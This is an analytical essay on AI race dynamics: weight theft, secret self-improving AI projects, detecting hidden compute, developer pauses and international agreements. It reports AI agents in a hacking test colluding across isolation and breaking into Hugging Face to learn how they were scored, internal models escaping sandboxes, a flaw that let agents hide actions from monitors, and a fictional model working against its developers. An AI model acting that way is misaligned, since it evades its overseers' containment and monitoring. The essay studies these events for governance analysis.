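A self-improving AI would be an obvious top-priority target for a rival state, so its developer would need SL5 security. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach without much new research and government help.

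The leading companies do not seem to be close. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures were not meant to stop the most sophisticated attackers, such as states that specifically target the company. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies could not keep out foreign intelligence services, which would put them below SL5 and probably below SL4. That is an outside judgement, however. Companies have good reasons not to publish details of their defences, and nobody has published a full audit against RAND's levels.

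No state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading model. Representative Ro Khanna sent letters about such theft in autumn 2026, and press coverage of them said that few cases are known. This is weak reassurance, since a successful spy agency would not announce what it had taken and a company might never notice. States may also not have tried very hard, because they could easily buy access to a model or wait a few months for an open-weight one. If a leader stopped selling its best model, rivals would lose both options and have more reason to steal it.

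AI may also make intrusions easier. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts published models and data. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI did not establish that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

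METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was being scored, and they were not after a rival's model. Hugging Face may also be easier to break into than the systems where a laboratory keeps its best weights. But the breach shows that AI agents can carry out a large intrusion into a real company even when nobody has told them to. RAND's levels are based partly on how many skilled people an attacker employs. If agents can replace most of those people, a criminal group might manage an attack that once required a state agency. Defenders can use the same agents to find and repair weaknesses, and nobody knows yet which side will gain more.

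### What stolen weights are worth

A thief can run the leader's current model and use it to develop a successor. The thief can also remove the safeguards, adapt the model to its own purposes and distil it without restrictions, using the full output probabilities, which the leader never sells.

The number of chips a thief has limits what it can do with a stolen model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte of memory. A single copy needs at least six chips that hold 192 gigabytes each, plus room for its working data. If the leader has enough compute to run 200,000 copies as researchers, a thief with a fifth of that compute can run about 40,000. The thief also needs compute for experiments and for training the next model. A small criminal group would gain a powerful tool but would not become a serious competitor in AI research.

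The thief also doesn't automatically get the leader's later improvements, so how soon it falls behind again depends on its compute. The earlier example from Gan's model had a single theft at month 12 of the leader's 18-month takeoff. The next table extends that example to thieves with different amounts of compute, each of which starts six months behind the leader and learns from it only through the theft.

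| Follower's compute, as a share of the leader's | Months behind the leader in reaching 1, without theft | Months behind, with theft | Position when the leader reaches 1, with theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.7 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Half | 6 | 2 | 0.66 |
| A fifth | 12 | 5.4 | 0.49 |
| A tenth | 17 | 8.5 | 0.42 |

Theft saves the most time, almost nine months, for the thief with the least compute, but that thief still finishes last. A follower with as much compute as the leader saves less than two months and finishes level with the leader. China as a whole is probably near the third row. Just Security cites an October 2025 analysis that gave the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of about five to one. Smuggled chips and rented data centres abroad would raise China's share, while dividing the chips among several companies would reduce what any one of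 them could use.

These figures favor the thief because they are based on the assumption that it can improve the stolen system as well as the original builders can. It may lack their training code, data and staff, and it might need weeks to get the model running on different chips. However, a thief that could steal the weights once might be able to do so every month, and it would never be far behind as long as it kept its access.

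The best-known worked example is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. *AI 2027* describes a leading American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, whose models are about six months behind. In the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute. By early 2027, OpenBrain's Agent-2 can triple the company's pace of algorithmic progress, and in February the Chinese government steals Agent-2's weights.

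DeepCent benefits from Agent-2 immediately, but it has fewer chips to run it on. By March, OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of a better model, Agent-3. By September it has Agent-4, which makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. By then, the theft and a national effort have cut DeepCent's lag by two-thirds, to about two months. At Agent-4's pace, however, two months amount to more than eight years of ordinary progress.

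The numbers are guesses, and events in 2026 have not followed the plot closely enough to confirm them. In the story, the two-month lag matters mostly because it affects what the Americans decide. They find signs that Agent-4 is working against them and must choose between slowing down to investigate and pressing on because DeepCent is so close. The scenario has two endings, one for each choice.

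## Whether a self-improving AI project could stay secret

Followers train their own models on the outputs of models that a leader sells, and they invest in methods they have seen succeed. A leader could deny them both opportunities by keeping its self-improving AI in-house and saying nothing about it. Whether it would then remain the only actor with the capability depends on what it can hide and for how long.

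### Existence, capability and method

A developer can try to hide that a project exists, how capable its system is, or how the system works.

| What the leader hides | What gives it away | What a follower gains by learning it |
|---|---|---|
| The project's existence | Data centres, chip purchases, power use, hiring | A reason to watch the leader, and perhaps to start a project of its own |
| The system's capability | Products, scientific results, break-ins, documents for investors, staff who talk to journalists | Evidence that the goal is within reach, which can unlock money |
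| The method | Departing staff, spies, stolen files | Fewer dead ends and less compute spent on experiments |

Followers have sometimes responded more to news that a technology works than to news that a project exists. Soviet leaders, for example, did little with their spies' reports of a British atomic bomb project until Hiroshima showed that such a bomb worked.

Methods are easier to protect, as GCHQ's long-hidden ciphers show. Anthropic seems to have made a similar distinction in 2026, when it let METR publish an estimate of how much automation had sped up its research but held back much of the evidence behind it. Its rivals therefore know that automating research is worthwhile, but have to work out the details themselves.

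### Why a leader might hide the project

A company normally wants customers for its best model. Once that model can do AI research, the company may gain more by using its chips to speed up its own work than by serving customers. Publicity would also become more dangerous, because it could attract thieves working for a rival state, spur competitors to race harder, or cause a public panic that leads the government to halt the project or take it over. A government that ran the project itself would probably treat it as a military secret.

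A few scientists might be able to direct thousands of AI workers, so the project might not need the hundreds of employees whom skeptics usually cite when they doubt that such a secret could last. The company can record everything the AI workers write, erase their memories and cut off their contact with the outside world. It could avoid a conspicuous wave of departures by moving its junior researchers to unrelated teams, and it could use AI to search staff computers for signs of a leak. AI assistants could give each employee still on the project only the information a task required.

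Suppose that everyone who knows the secret has a 1% chance of leaking it during the project, independently of the others. If *n* people know, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is over 99% for 500 people but only 18% for 20. The true risk per person is unknown and would change as the team shrank, because a company would keep the people it trusted most, but each of them would know more.

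The larger weakness in this argument is that it assumes the AI workers will do as they are told. They may not leak secrets to friends as human staff do, but they may expose the project by attacking another company's computers. The break-in at Hugging Face drew attention to OpenAI models that the public had never used. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that researchers have found the newest internal models difficult or even impossible to contain in tests. Chan and colleagues also point out that a smaller research staff has less time for oversight, so the company might be slow to notice such behavior.

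### How well the secret would hold

The data centres needed for a self-improving AI project are too big to hide, but a company would build most of them before the intelligence explosion began. From outside, a data centre running AI systems that do research looks much like one that serves customers, so the company could hide how capable its AI had become. The project's existence would still be obvious, and because only a few companies could attempt it, governments and rivals would know which ones to watch.

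Money is harder to obtain secretly. A company could fund itself by selling weaker models to the public, which would also supply any customer data it needed for training, or by serving a few rich clients such as trading firms. Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell spent about $54 billion of private money on the Gorgon gas project in Australia, but their investors knew what they were paying for. AI investors will also ask what their money is for, and Anthropic has already told prospective investors about its acceleration. A government could fund a project without such disclosures.

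Foreign spies would probably find out about the project, which is one reason a government might not try to keep it secret. But a rival state that found out would have no reason to announce it, so the project could stay hidden from the public and smaller companies while the best-equipped rival government knew all about it.

Employees might still raise the alarm, but outsiders could dismiss them because people have exaggerated AI's abilities for years. A company could also spread false rumours so that nobody would believe a true one. A convincing whistleblower would probably need documents or samples of the system's work. Yet when Mills published the accounts of more than two dozen people in November, with little public proof, some politicians took them seriously. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved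 to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the next year to act.

This suggests that many insiders speaking together can get attention, but it does not show that governments would respond in time. If the explosion lasted six months, a government that waited until the next year could miss most of it.

Reporting laws could help governments learn of a self-improving AI project sooner. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers report the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of the models they run in-house. The recommendations are intended partly for the private reports required under laws in California and New York and an EU code of practice. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that the line between regulated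 "deployment" and exempt "research" is unclear. A company might therefore avoid the obligations by calling a system that runs its laboratory a research project.

### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. The 14 main questions covered how AI would speed up AI research, what organisations would do with systems that could do this, and which risks and rules mattered.

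Twenty interviewees gave a clear answer about whether companies would release such systems. Ten expected companies to keep them in-house, four expected public release, and six expected a mixture or thought it would depend on the company. For example, a company could keep its strongest model private and sell a cheaper one distilled from it. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of the 25 interviewees expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for themselves. That figure may include most of the people who gave mixed answers.

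The most common reason for expecting secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that selling the model would help competitors. Ten people mentioned the shortage of compute. One estimated that $100,000 of compute might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) uses the term "incentive flip" for the point at which using a model in-house becomes more valuable than selling it.

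By contrast, ten interviewees thought that financial pressure would force companies to release their models. A start-up founder said that the labs needed to raise another $20 billion every year and had to show growing revenue to get it. Seven expected the government to step in, and one of them predicted an FBI raid. Three doubted that a company could keep its advantage even if it tried, because staff change jobs, spies steal secrets and others make the same discoveries.

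The reasons interviewees gave are more informative than the percentages. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of whom they recruited through personal contacts and recommendations. A single researcher developed the categories, and Claude sorted the answers about release into them. The interviews took place before most of the evidence from 2026 appeared.

### The unreleased models of 2026

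That evidence fits the expectation that companies would hold back their best models, though for different reasons. Mills's sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they were selling, and that many employees doubted the companies could release them safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models in-house permanently, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a compromise in which customers would get limited access through products for business, science and mathematics.

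Whatever the motive, followers can't collect the model's answers. A narrow product for mathematicians would give them some material, but much less than a general model would.

Anthropic and OpenAI have been open about what some of their unreleased models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. For now, both companies seem to value prestige more than secrecy. Outsiders learned of other unreleased models against the companies' wishes, through the attack on Hugging Face and Mills's sources.

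How long staff had been using these models is mostly unknown. The clearest figure is for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 after what it reported as six months of safety work. News of an accident can get out much faster. In September 2026 an internal research model at OpenAI got past its network isolation, and within about a week there were reports that the company had paused work on its most capable models. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) cites an OpenAI statement of 18 November that the pause had lasted from 20 September to 1 October.

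Governments can also take a model away from the public. Field notes that the US government temporarily suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

A delay of a few months between internal use and release matters little at the ordinary pace of progress, but it would matter much more during an intelligence explosion. Suppose the leader in Gan's model releases each system three months after building it. Three months into the takeoff, the leader is at 0.04 on the capability index and the public is still using a system at 0. At month 18 the leader finishes at 1, but a rival judging it by its newest public system would put it at 0.49.

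### Finding a project from its chips, power and staff

A hidden project could use secret data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out how small such a site must be for outsiders to be likely to miss it. It measures size in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which looks out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

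Electricity records have a similar limit. A steady load of 10 MW stands out, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have loads like that too. A state might also generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 MW and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce more.

Sales records can reveal computing clusters that satellites miss. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace all but about a million of the rest, which would roughly limit how large a hidden cluster could be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says that even a classified government project has probably bought its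 chips through traceable channels at some point.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites of 10,000 chips or more if nobody is trying to hide them, but they cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) mentions underwater data centres and training spread over many small clusters as especially hard cases. These estimates use public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

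A site that escaped detection would be a weak competitor unless it had stolen weights or more efficient training methods. Running one copy of a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes at least 13 H100s. A hidden site with 100,000 H100s could run about 7,700 copies, with no chips left for experiments. If the leader had two million of the same chips, the site would have a twentieth of its compute, and by Gan's square-root rule it would progress at about 22% of the leader's speed from the same starting point. Stolen weights would give the site a much better start, and more efficient training methods would reduce the number of chips it needed.

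A secret project would be harder for outsiders to detect in a data centre they already know about, because satellites can find the building but not show what the chips are doing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that AI research needs relatively few chips and leaves fewer physical traces than past weapons programmes.

Chan and colleagues list several signs that a company has automated its research. The company may employ fewer researchers, use more of its compute for its own AI workers than for customers, or spend a growing share of its research budget on compute. Outsiders can estimate the number of researchers from sites such as LinkedIn, and can estimate very roughly how the company divides its compute from published spending.

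All of these signs can mislead. A company might hire more researchers while automating, because people become more valuable as long as some tasks still need them, and it might dismiss staff simply because money is short. Its use of compute also depends on customer demand and on how efficient its models are. Analysts could look for a company with far more chips than its customers seem to need, but a developer that served a small, efficient public model could hide a large surplus. The full accounts would be much more revealing, but they are in the company's hands. (Inspectors working under a treaty could check the chips directly.)

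A drop in published research can also hint at a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American journals and inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb. AI companies already publish much less than they used to, so a further drop would be harder to notice.

### What secrecy does to the number of winners

Secrecy most slows the followers that depend most on the leader. In Gan's model, cutting off all diffusion delays a follower with little research capacity by nearly two years, but a rival with as much compute as the leader still finishes soon after the leader does. Secrecy would therefore most likely narrow the field to a few rivals with large research programmes of their own, and perhaps a state that can steal the leader's model.

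Those rivals' reactions could lengthen or shorten the leader's time alone. A laboratory that saw no danger might use most of its chips to serve customers. If it halved the share of its compute that goes to research, its takeoff in Gan's model would last 22.1 months. An alarmed laboratory might put all its compute into research instead of half, and its takeoff in the same model would last 14.4 months. The difference of almost eight months is longer than most of the lags between leading laboratories today.

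The leading companies seem more likely to be alarmed than complacent about their rivals' unseen progress. Each knows that its best model is ahead of the one it sells, and will suspect the same of the others. Rivals who cannot see the leader's progress may also overestimate it, as American officials overestimated the Soviet missile force in the late 1950s. Complacency is a more realistic danger for governments and for companies without strong models of their own.

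Secrecy also makes it hard to tell who is leading. Suppose two laboratories reach the same capability on the same day, but one releases its model after two months and the other after six. Outsiders will see a four-month lag that does not exist, much as they overestimated DeepMind's lag before it revealed Gopher. Laboratories have the same problem judging one another, so several could go through the takeoff at once, each believing that it was alone or about to lose. None would know whether it could safely slow down, and a government that wanted to stop the leader would not know which laboratory that was.

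## Whether the others could refrain or be stopped

People have sometimes passed up technologies that looked both feasible and valuable, though Mechanize's founders claim that no society can turn down a technology with overwhelming gains. The cases where they did give some idea of when followers might hold back from building a self-improving AI.

### Technologies that people left unbuilt

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, describes technologies that people delayed or abandoned even though many at the time thought them inevitable. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. The Soviet Union cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet. England went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas has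 since listed about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need proper study.

He thinks people underestimate how common restraint is, because weapons that were built are better remembered than those that weren't, and historians tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. But some of his cases may not show much restraint. He says electric cars lost to petrol cars in America partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but the batteries of the time also held far less energy than a tank of petrol.

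The research group AI Impacts looked for harder cases, in which somebody had a strong incentive to go ahead. The figures below are the group's rough estimates, from *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

| Technology | Value given up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments |
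| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Bans, costly safety rules and public opposition |
| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test Covid vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives | Ethics boards |

*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) concludes that social norms can hold back a very valuable technology, especially when regulations back them up. Regulators also have a reason to be cautious, since people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good. Scientists have the most influence early on, but their restraint can be fragile. Research on reflecting sunlight was nearly taboo until leading climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on it in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold.

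Korzekwa mainly doubts whether anyone in a position to act in these cases would have collected the benefits. Much of the gain from nuclear power, for example, is cleaner air, which no company can sell. This doubt is weaker for cooling the Earth, because AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that a large country could gain at least tens of billions of dollars a year from a programme costing $1–10 billion.

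A more important difference from AI is that others' use of the three technologies did not threaten those who declined them. Italy banned nuclear power while France built many reactors, and this did not enable France to dominate Italy. A government that expects AI to give a rival a decisive strategic advantage has a much stronger reason to go ahead.

Maas also names features that helped developers abandon a technology on their own. In some cases, the work took a long time, had an uncertain payoff and produced nothing profitable along the way. In others, a single institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. He judges that AI mostly lacks these features. Several companies are building it, and each new model earns money. Korzekwa adds that a single powerful AI might cause a global disaster, so rules that stopped most projects, as nuclear regulation did in some countries, could still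 fail.

Restraint will also be harder once a leader has a working self-improving AI. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulation can prevent an invention much more easily than it can prevent others from copying one, because copiers already have a design and can see the benefits. Most of the cases above, by contrast, concern technologies that nobody had yet shown to be decisive. The best reason for optimism about restraint is that AI depends on large numbers of chips, which governments can track.

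### What developers and governments did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training in 2026, so developers can pause even when rivals are close. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* and OpenAI's statement of 18 November.

| Developer | What it paused | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks (announced 18 August) |
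| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Its riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks (announced 31 August) |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |

These pauses followed security failures. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. During the September pause, OpenAI cut off internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026). Before resuming, it fixed the flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later described further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide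 hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

The September pause lasted 11 days, about 6% of a six-month lag, so OpenAI lost little of any lead it had. The company was also fixing its own systems, which it needed to do anyway. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that a developer would stop long enough to let a rival overtake it.

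Anthropic's policy suggests that it might not refrain. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February and dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. As Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses*, Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The leading American companies are often within weeks of one another, so this condition may rarely hold. It also makes the leader less likely to stop when more competitors are close behind.

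In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies take in outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Employees of AI companies made their own appeal in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

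Outside evaluators can show whether a company is taking risks, but they do not slow it down. The coordinated pace that Amodei wanted would require several companies to accept limits together, and neither Altman nor Anthropic pledged to do that.

The US government did not impose limits either. President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. In September he and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed on regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both governments say the talks are for exchanging views on risks and benefits, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Their descriptions are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI.

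On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to continue the talks in Shenzhen later that month. A direct channel could keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, and the talks might lead to an agreement. But the announced terms do not require anyone to slow down.

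### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for an agreement is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published in July 2026 in a scenario called *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

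Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains how the agreement could work between governments that expect each other to cheat. They would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They would find existing chips by looking for large data centres and tracing sales records, then move the chips to licensed data centres where each side's inspectors could see what the other was doing. The AI Futures Project estimates that the search would find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion.

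China might agree because it shares some of America's worries about AI and because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Companies would keep training models, but only up to a capability ceiling that both countries raised together, and the models would be available worldwide. If this worked, no single actor would have the capability alone.

The authors do not think the agreement could last forever. Arms treaties tend to collapse eventually, a hidden project would make progress, and better chips and methods would let people train dangerous models with less equipment, so they want to use the pause to make AI safe enough to keep developing. By contrast, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes halting development until it could proceed without the risks, and enforcing the halt by limiting the scale of training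 and banning dangerous research.

In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one critic argued that Plan A does too little to stop researchers from finding a method that produces superhuman AI on modest hardware. Inspections of large data centres would then miss it. The critic wanted to restrict what researchers may publish and to have Chinese and American officials work in each other's laboratories. Another participant replied that both governments would then learn the new method and could use it secretly. A third preferred strict limits on the supply of chips, which would slow progress even if researchers kept finding better methods.

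Plan A's weakest point may be political. The scenario assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, including seeking a joint slowdown while it is ahead. In 2026 the US president was moving in the opposite direction.

### Why a pause gets harder to keep

A pause also has to remain worth keeping for both countries. Gan works out when a leader and a follower would each find it worth keeping, and finds that the agreement can fail even if the capability gap between them never changes.

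In his example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances while the other waits gets 3.2, unless monitors discover it in time for the other to restart, in which case both get 1.0. Suppose the monitors would make *m* discoveries a month on average, and the other country has *w* months in which a discovery would still be useful. They discover the cheating in time with probability 1 − exp(−*mw*). Cheating stops being attractive when

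mw ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383

Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. So *m* can be at most 0.056, which means *w* must be at least 6.9 months.

If the follower cheats, *w* is the time it needs to catch up with the paused leader. This time gets shorter during the pause because both countries keep adding chips, and a secret programme that starts later has more of them.

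| Month of the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed to deter it (*m*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and from then on the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries are willing to pay. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds through month 31.8. By then, so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement is not worth signing.

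The dates depend on invented payoffs, and Gan presents them as an illustration. The assumption that cheating is worthwhile once the follower catches up is also questionable. In the same example, the leader restarts and still finishes first, so cheating would be worthwhile only if a temporary lead were useful in itself.

The agreement is also less secure than the word "deter" suggests. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of going undetected until it was too late. Reducing that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would require a rate of 0.19 discoveries a month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for. Even with enough monitoring, both countries might race because each expected the other to.

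An agreement between near equals is harder to keep. A follower with as much compute as the leader and a six-month lag could catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement could begin at the original monitoring cost. At half that cost, an agreement could begin, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months. Lasting agreements are therefore hardest to reach when a second success is most likely.

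Promising to match each other's safety research would help, because it makes cooperation safer and so more valuable. In Gan's example, this extends the agreement to month 25.5. But greater danger does not always help. If a race ended in catastrophe 80% of the time, as in Gan's full scenario, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart after catching the follower cheating. The follower would know this, so it would have little to fear from being caught. The threat to restart would become believable only after about six months of safety research.

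Plan A's control of chips could slow or even stop the follower's progress towards the paused leader in Gan's model. If inspectors kept new chips away from any secret programme, Gan's main follower would need about 15 months to catch up, whenever it started. This figure comes from solving his equation with the follower's compute held constant, and it assumes that nobody finds more efficient methods in the meantime. Inspectors would have to keep control of the chips for the whole pause, which is difficult but more concrete than judging a rival's intentions.

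### Sabotage and force

Without an agreement, rivals might try to stop the leader themselves. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states already have the means to do this. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and so might not try.

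The rivals could begin by spying on the project and covertly damaging its training runs. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centres' power or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. The paper recommends that states make clear in advance what would provoke each response, and that they build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

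Sabotage might cost a rival much less than matching the leader, but the rival would have to know when to attack. Attacking early risks war over a project that might have failed anyway, while waiting may give the leader time to build a system that can defend itself. A rival that judged the leader by its released models could easily miss the last three months of Gan's takeoff, when the leader makes half its progress. The leader could also rebuild its data centres, so the rival might have to attack repeatedly.

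A leader could try to stop the others by force, but attacking another great power before its own AI is decisively stronger would invite retaliation, possibly with nuclear weapons. Restricting rivals' access to chips, as the United States already does to China, is much less dangerous but only slows them down. The leader would be safer waiting until its AI could disable a rival's defences, which is one reason a rival might attack first.

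### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing undermines itself. It assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to protect themselves. If so, other governments would see the leader's project as a threat to their survival and might attack it before it was finished.

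A government could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, if it kept the project secret, or if the rivals thought they could win. The rivals would understand the stakes if governments are well informed, as assumed here. Katzke and Futerman think the project would probably have to be too large to keep secret. If the rivals expect to win, the race must be close, so the leader cannot count on winning.

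The winner could also lose control of its system. A system strong enough to defeat the armies of great powers could defeat its owner too, and a race leaves less time to make it safe. Even if the system obeyed, it would give whoever controlled it enormous power in the country that built it, which could end democracy there.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the contest is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers that both hold back and races only if it expects the other to. Gan instead assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by cheating while the other holds back. Which game applies can depend on the chance that a lone racer causes a catastrophe. Gan assumes a 20% chance, which gives successful cheating a payoff of 3.2. With his other values unchanged, this payoff is 5 × (1 − *p*) − 0.8, where *p* is the chance of catastrophe. It falls below the 2.5 payoff for mutual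 restraint when *p* is above 34%. Two governments could therefore disagree about which game they are in because one thinks the technology is much more dangerous than the other does.

The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* is weaker if AI improves gradually. The paper accepts that other states could then keep up, so no one would gain a decisive advantage and there would be less reason to race or attack. It also predicts that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from commercial AI, which would make an agreement easier to verify. That prediction does not fit the events of 2026 well, because OpenAI and Anthropic use closely related models to serve customers and to automate their own research.

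### What players do in a strategy game

People can use role-playing games to explore whether competitors would cooperate in an AI race, since a real race can't be repeated. In one such game, Intelligence Rising, players lead governments and AI companies through several years of development and decide what to build and whom to work with.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two colleagues, draws on the experience of people who ran 43 simulation games over four years. Races often made the simulated world less stable. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but had trouble making them hold. Cybersecurity and unexpected crises could change who was ahead. The findings are patterns the organisers noticed rather than counts of outcomes, so they do not show how often players raced or cooperated.

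Such a game can reveal problems that planners missed, such as a player stealing a model that everybody assumed was secure, but it is a poor guide to probabilities. The designers decide how fast AI improves and how well sabotage works, and players who know that nobody will die may take risks that a real leader would not. Players may also cooperate more easily than real governments, since they can talk across a table and have no voters or generals to persuade.
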